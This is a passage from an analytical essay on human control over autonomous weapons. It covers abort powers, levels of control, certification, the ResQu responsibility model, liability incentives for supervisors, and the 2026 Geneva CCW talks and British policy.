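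When an operator lacks the authority to abort, control can pass to someone else. If the operator in the radar attack needs her commander's permission to cancel, he controls the attack, provided that she can reach him and he understands what she has seen. If he doesn't understand it, neither of them is in control, because neither has both the knowledge and the authority needed to cancel.

An operator's willingness to abort is the hardest condition to check from outside, because an operator who would never contradict the machine has the same record as one who has never had a reason to. Her superiors can find out which she is by deliberately including errors by the machine in exercises.

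A supervisor can fail to stop many mistaken attacks even if each of the four conditions usually holds. Suppose that each holds in 90% of the attacks that ought to stop, independently of the others. All four then hold in 0.9<sup>4</sup>, or about 66%, of those attacks, and the supervisor fails to stop the other third. If the failures tend to occur together, as they might in a sudden raid, all four conditions hold in more than 66% of the attacks, but in no more than 90%.

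### A brake or a steering wheel

Even when all four conditions hold, the supervisor has only a veto. She can prevent any strike she objects to, but she cannot make the munition choose the more important of two radars. Few people would say that a passenger drives a train because he can pull the emergency brake, and the supervisor's position is similar.

Whether the power to abort is enough depends on what human control is for. Amoroso and Tamburrini give human control three purposes: preventing breaches of the law, making someone accountable, and ensuring that a moral agent makes the decisions that affect people's lives, bodies and property. A power to abort can prevent breaches, and it gives investigators someone to question afterwards. It does less to ensure that a moral agent makes the decisions, because the system's decision takes effect if the supervisor does nothing.

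In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018) set two conditions for control. The system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts. Its actions must also be traceable to at least one person who understands it and accepts moral responsibility for it. Neither condition mentions a stop button. The radar-hunting munition fails the first condition on its own because it doesn't react to the van, but the munition and an attentive operator might meet it together. A weapon with better sensors and a narrower task might meet it without the operator, so on this definition the power to abort is one way to achieve control but is not always necessary.

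### Matching the level to the weapon

Amoroso and Tamburrini reject any single standard of control for all weapons. The Dutch position is that a commander can exercise control while planning the attack. Amoroso and Tamburrini consider this too loose for targets that appear only after launch. But a strict rule for every weapon would also cover guns that shoot down rockets, where a weaker form of control may be enough. They propose five levels of control, adapted from the roboticist Noel Sharkey.

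| Level | Who does what | Where it would be acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack | Anywhere, as one of the two default levels |
| L2 | Software suggests targets and a person chooses | Anywhere, as the other default level |
| L3 | Software selects a target and a person must approve it | Against targets that planners have already mapped, or in structured settings where a person has confirmed that there are no civilians |
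| L4 | Software selects and attacks, and a person can override it or abort | In defence of sites or vehicles with people in them |
| L5 | Software selects and attacks with no further human involvement | Nowhere |

States would have to agree on each exception to L1 and L2 as an "if-then" rule based on the mission, the place and the way the weapon works. Loitering, swarming and learned decision-making all make a weapon less predictable, which is a reason for more control. The munition in the radar attack loiters and does not defend anyone's position, so under this scheme a power to abort would not be enough, and its operator would at least have to approve the strike. The difference matters most if the link fails before she answers, because the munition then strikes at L4 but not at L3.

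The exception for defensive systems is open to challenge, since the Patriot battery that destroyed the British Tornado was also defending people. Amoroso and Tamburrini can reply that their proposal would also require operators to learn the limits of automatic targeting, and systems to give them understandable information and the reasons for a proposed action. The Patriot crews had too little training and too little information. The proposal is also stricter than American policy, which exempts supervised weapons from special review even when they defend uncrewed vehicles. The stricter rule seems right, because a few seconds' delay in defending an empty vehicle risks only equipment.

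### Certifying the weapon

Mary Cummings, a former Navy fighter pilot who ran the missile-supervision experiment with Stephanie Guerlain, doubts that people can do L4 supervision well. In Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), she notes that some weapons send back pictures until impact, which gives a pilot a brief chance to divert them. But stress, time pressure and biased judgement make mistakes likely then. Even a fully attentive person needs about half a second to see a problem and react.

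People also make such mistakes when they have full control. In 1994, American F-15 fighters enforcing a no-fly zone over northern Iraq mistook two US Army Black Hawk helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people aboard. A controller on a radar aircraft had cleared the helicopters to enter the zone, but a colleague on the same aircraft who was talking to the fighters did not know this. One investigation counted 130 human errors that contributed to the accident.

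Cummings would therefore replace meaningful human control with "meaningful human certification". A senior decision-maker would certify that a target is legitimate and state under what conditions. The manufacturer and the armed forces would then have to prove through rigorous testing that the weapon identifies such targets, and responds to unexpected events, better than people would in similar circumstances. She thinks there is an obligation to use a weapon that meets that standard. She would also end the indemnity that protects American arms manufacturers from liability for accidents on the battlefield.

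Cummings's other main example shows why certification needs a backup. In May 1999 an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three journalists. The intended target was a warehouse about 500 yards away, but faulty maps and a poor review had produced the wrong coordinates. Cummings points out that it is at least clear who is accountable for an error in certification. But senior people had still approved the wrong target. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, told Congress that July that an intelligence officer had raised doubts about the target before the strike. If that officer had been able to suspend the attack, the embassy might not have been bombed.

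Cummings also acknowledges that engineers do not know how to test learning-based systems for conditions they have not foreseen. She wrote before Ukrainian drones began locking on to vehicles with onboard AI, so her low opinion of machine vision may be out of date, but a drone that can follow a truck has not passed the test she proposes. Until a weapon passes that test, her evidence is a good reason not to rely on aborts as the main safeguard, but a weaker reason to remove them, especially where a mistaken abort would do little harm.

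### Placing judgement before launch

In *A Human-Centric Framework*, a study for the US Army War College, Deveraux (2026) argues that people are always in control of autonomous weapons because they design them, give them missions and decide when and where to use them. He thinks policymakers focus too much on what an operator can do after activation. He proposes rules under four headings. Certification would cover the people who plan and launch attacks, whereas Cummings would certify the weapons. Authority would cover what a commander must do before using an autonomous weapon, and Deveraux thinks that lawful planning by a trained staff provides the necessary judgement. Restrictions would come mainly from a checklist for each mission. Accountability would include compulsory investigations and possibly a database of mishaps like the one for military aviation.

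This approach is strongest when nobody could intervene anyway. A commander whose drones will fly beyond radio range gains nothing from an abort button, but a careful checklist may save lives. The checklist also makes it harder for her to blame the operator for a badly planned attack.

Deveraux uses "control" too broadly. A driver who falls asleep at the wheel chose the car, the road and the time of the journey. He is responsible for the crash, but he was not in control when it happened. The legal duty to call off an attack exists because even good planning can miss something. Deveraux also cites mines as a precedent for letting weapons kill without direct supervision, but the ICRC says armies have used them with less restraint than any other autonomous weapon.

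Hepworth and colleagues prefer "meaningful human command" to "meaningful human control", which they think assumes machines with little autonomy and commanders who micromanage. In Australian doctrine, control covers only part of a subordinate's activities, while command includes responsibility, authority, decision-making, leadership and accountability. Hepworth and colleagues base their proposal on mission command, in which a commander sets the purpose, the acceptable risk and the desired result, and subordinates decide how to achieve it. Commanders have long relied on subordinates they cannot reach, and they are still considered to be in command.

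The comparison depends on what the subordinate can do. A lieutenant who finds a school where the map shows a barracks can understand that the order no longer makes sense. She can refuse a manifestly unlawful order, and a court can try her if she obeys it. Hepworth and colleagues judge that machines can meet several principles of mission command only in some contexts. They also list monitoring the situation and progress among the functions of mission command, so even by their account a commander who has given clear orders has reason to keep watching.

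### Sparing people the law would allow a soldier to kill

The discussion so far has treated aborting as a way to prevent mistakes. The legal scholars Yuval Shany and Yahli Shereshevsky (2025) argue that humans should keep discretion beyond complying with the law, which gives the power to abort a further purpose. The law sets a minimum of restraint, and a soldier may decide to spare someone she could lawfully kill. A weapon that attacked every lawful target it found would remove that possibility, even if it followed the law perfectly.

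Michael Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) includes the example of the poet Robert Graves, an officer in the First World War, who saw a German soldier bathing behind the lines and did not want to shoot a naked man. Graves handed the rifle to his sergeant, who shot the German. The story supports the case for discretion, because Graves had a choice that no rule required him to have. It also shows that discretion offers little protection when the next person decides differently.

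Soldiers can also use discretion cruelly, by looking for reasons to strike. If a supervisor can only stop attacks, she can be more merciful than her orders but not more violent. But she needs to see the people she might spare. A radar operator who sees only a symbol on a map has little reason to feel what Graves felt. Commanders can also write some restraint into the orders, such as a ban on striking soldiers who are running away, but only for situations they have thought of.

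### Measuring the supervisor's share

Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer (2020) developed the Responsibility Quantification model, or ResQu, to measure how much of an outcome is due to the human and how much to the automation. It uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. Complete certainty has an entropy of zero, and a fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. If *U* is entropy, *Z* the outcome and *A* what the automation has contributed, the human share is

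*R* = *U*(*Z* | *A*) / *U*(*Z*).

The numerator is the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once the automation's contribution is known. The human share is therefore zero if the machine's output fully predicts the outcome, and 100% if the output doesn't help predict it.

Suppose that a munition's software examines 200 radio signals, accepts 100 as radars and rejects the rest. The operator stops 10 of the 100 attacks and cannot order an attack on a rejected signal. Of the 200 signals, 90 therefore lead to a strike, a probability of 0.45, and the entropy of the outcome is

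−0.45 log<sub>2</sub> 0.45 − 0.55 log<sub>2</sub> 0.55 ≈ 0.99 bits.

For rejected signals, the outcome is certain. For accepted ones, there is a 10% chance that she stops the attack, which has an entropy of 0.47 bits. Half the signals are of each kind, so the average remaining uncertainty is about 0.23 bits, and

*R* ≈ 0.23/0.99 ≈ 24%.

If she stopped only one attack in 100, her share would fall to about 4%. If she never stopped any, it would be zero, even though her power to abort was the same in all three cases. The model's most useful lesson for the argument about control is that a power its holder hardly ever uses explains very little of what happens.

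A high share is not necessarily good. An operator who stopped 10 attacks at random would also score 24%. A careful operator who let a nearly perfect weapon continue might score close to zero, even though she would have stopped it if it had gone wrong. The figure is an average over many strikes, so investigators should be wary of applying it to a single one. It measures influence, which is only part of moral or legal responsibility.

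Douer and Meyer (2021) tested the model in two laboratory experiments in which people classified items with help from automatic systems of varying quality. Its predictions correlated strongly with the influence people actually had and with how responsible they felt. The exception was people who were poor at the task but had a much better system. They relied on it less than they should have, and so took on more responsibility than the model recommended. The researchers concluded that putting a human in the loop does not ensure that the human contributes much.

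### Who answers for an abort

A supervisor who can stop an attack may have to answer for stopping it or for letting it continue. Criminal liability for failing to stop an unlawful strike generally requires a guilty state of mind, which Amoroso and Tamburrini describe as intent, knowledge or recklessness. An operator who recognises an ambulance and lets the munition hit it could face prosecution. An operator who misses the ambulance because she is watching 16 munitions probably could not, and a fair investigation would examine who assigned her that many.

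Investigators may not ask, because the operator is the easiest person to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish (2019) calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The operator takes the blame for a failure in a system over which they had little control. Adding an abort button to a weapon can make this worse if its real effect is to give the manufacturer and the commander someone else to blame.

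The opposite mistake is to stop an attack that should have continued. Jensen and Sharp propose penalties for people who intervene in an autonomous weapon's operation without justification. There is a case for this, because needless intervention can lead to deaths if tests show that the weapon makes fewer mistakes than its supervisors, and an officer who switches off a ship's defences without good reason should have to explain why. Punishing only failures to abort would also encourage supervisors to stop every attack.

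The danger is that penalties would deter justified aborts too. Let *a* be the penalty for wrongly stopping an attack and *b* the penalty for wrongly letting one continue. A supervisor who thinks only of her own interests will abort when the probability that the target is wrong exceeds

*a*/(*a* + *b*).

With equal penalties, the supervisor's threshold for aborting is 50%, so she would let the munition strike even with a 45% chance that the truck was civilian. In the earlier calculation, where hitting a civilian vehicle was nine times as bad as sparing a military one, the right threshold was 10%. To give her the right incentive, *b*, the penalty for a wrong strike, would have to be nine times *a*, the penalty for a wrong abort. If investigators discovered only one wrong strike in five but every wrong abort, *b* would have to be 45 times *a*.

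Judging aborts in hindsight adds to the problem. As in the earlier example of 500 engagements, most of a good supervisor's aborts may turn out to be mistaken, so a tribunal that looked only at results would often punish her for doing the right thing. Many supervisors would follow their consciences despite the risk, but it would be unwise to design a safeguard that depends on this.

Jensen and Sharp's idea is easier to defend if a tribunal judges the supervisor by what she knew at the time, as the law already does for commanders who launch attacks. The penalty should not apply to suspending an attack in good faith, particularly where the weapon can wait. It also should not apply to sparing a lawful target out of mercy, unless someone else was relying on the strike. With these exceptions, the penalty would cover only recklessness, sabotage and disobedience, most of which military law can already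 punish.

### Whether a machine may stop itself

Many people who would not let a machine attack on its own would let it abort on its own. This is consistent if the objection to autonomous attack is that a machine should not decide to take a life. If a munition breaks off because its software has detected a van, the people in the van are spared and would have little reason to object that no human was consulted. Directive 3000.09 already requires weapons to stop by themselves in some circumstances.

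The argument for letting software abort an attack on its own is weaker when stopping can also kill. If a ship's gun ceases fire because its software mistakes a missile for an airliner, the crew may die even though no person decided to stop firing. Software that selects where a diverted warhead lands also determines who is endangered. Planners can avoid leaving that choice to software by selecting the place in advance, as they do for the Storm Shadow missile.

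Resuming an attack is different from stopping one. If the munition breaks off when the van arrives and dives again without a human order once the van leaves, its software has determined when to strike. For anyone who objects to autonomous attack, this is a further reason to let the munition resume only on an explicit order.

The question is harder when the operator orders a strike and the software blocks it. At Kunduz, an automatic check against the no-strike list could have blocked the attack, and the crew's confidence in their own identification would have been a poor reason to let them override the check. But the list could be out of date, and soldiers under fire might be depending on the strike. One solution is for the software to suspend the attack and display the reason, so that a second person with access to other evidence can decide whether to continue. This takes longer, so it would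 not suit the defence of a ship.

### The talks in Geneva

The ICRC wants new law to require human supervision, timely intervention and deactivation. States have discussed such rules since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. A group of governmental experts spent three years drafting elements for a possible agreement and adopted them by consensus on 4 September 2026.

In a working paper written before the last session, the ICRC (2026) defended the draft's paragraph on human judgement and control, whose subparagraphs gave practical guidance on how to exercise them. It also supported requiring autonomous weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. It called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people directly, and for a rule restricting the others to targeting objects that are military by nature.

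The adopted text affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). But it omits the references to predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability, ethics and weapon design. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening widely supported provisions. The omission of predictability matters for aborts because a supervisor who cannot predict a weapon's next action has less time to prevent it.

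States disagreed about how far the power to intervene should extend. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, one delegation objected to a proposal that people should be able to "give effect to that judgment throughout the operation of the system". It argued that this implied constant human control, which contradicted the idea of autonomy, and that nobody could intervene meaningfully in the seconds available to an air-defence system. The second point is sound for a single engagement, but a person who cannot stop one burst can still switch the gun off before the next raid. A requirement to keep some power to intervene therefore need not mean constant control.

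In a meeting transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, the group's chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, said that the elements require control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the law of armed conflict, and specify how people exercise both. At the same meeting, Russia said that states should decide the form of control for themselves, while Austria said that humans must always remain in control. Just before the adoption, Türkiye said for the record that the text should not be read "as requiring constant direct human control" in every phase of a weapon's use, according to the United Nations transcript. It also understood one subparagraph to allow autonomous functions within limits that a person had authorised beforehand. Deveraux could accept that reading, but Amoroso and Tamburrini could not if it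 allowed a weapon to attack without a supervisor.

In den Bosch also recorded the group's understanding that its description of autonomous weapons depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. A weapon that can select and attack targets by itself is therefore not excluded merely because someone is watching and can abort the attack.

Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiating a binding agreement, 70 of them parties to the Convention and so entitled to vote. Those 70 are a majority of the parties, but the Convention works by consensus, so one state can block a decision. When the parties met again in November, Khaama Press, citing Reuters, reported in *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* that around 100 countries supported binding rules and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach.

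The compromise of 21 November 2026 gives a group of experts two years to produce an instrument. *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, in Yeni Şafak, reports that the parties agreed to "develop" one because some delegations objected to the word "negotiate". The experts will also recommend whether it should be legally binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said that a binding agreement was "still open", as Anews reported, while the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Meanwhile, no treaty specifically requires that a person be able to stop an autonomous weapon, but the general duty to call off unlawful attacks still applies.

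### Britain reconsiders who chooses the target

Since 2022, British policy has required "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. In June 2026 Semafor, citing the Financial Times, reported that defence officials were considering whether to drop the requirement that humans always choose the targets. One official said that Britain's adversaries "won't care about having a human in the loop". *Armi autonome, il Regno Unito apre all'uccisione senza controllo umano*, an article on the Italian technology site TecnoAndroid and a weaker source, reports that the Ministry of Defence began a review in February and that the armed forces minister, Al Carns, suggested that exceptional circumstances might require removing the human from the decision.

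The government has not announced such a change. After Britain joined the Geneva agreement, another defence minister, Luke Pollard, told Parliament that people must remain responsible and accountable for decisions to use force. He also said that weapons which select and engage targets must still have human involvement. UA.News reported his answer in *UK backs UN work on autonomous weapons document*, citing UK Defence Journal.

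Pollard's words do not rule out the change that officials were reportedly considering. A British commander could let a weapon choose its own targets, assign an operator to watch it and describe the operator's power to abort as context-appropriate human involvement. Amoroso and Tamburrini would accept that description for a gun defending a crewed warship, but not for a loitering munition searching for trucks near a town. The phrase does not specify which of these weapons needs more than an abort button.
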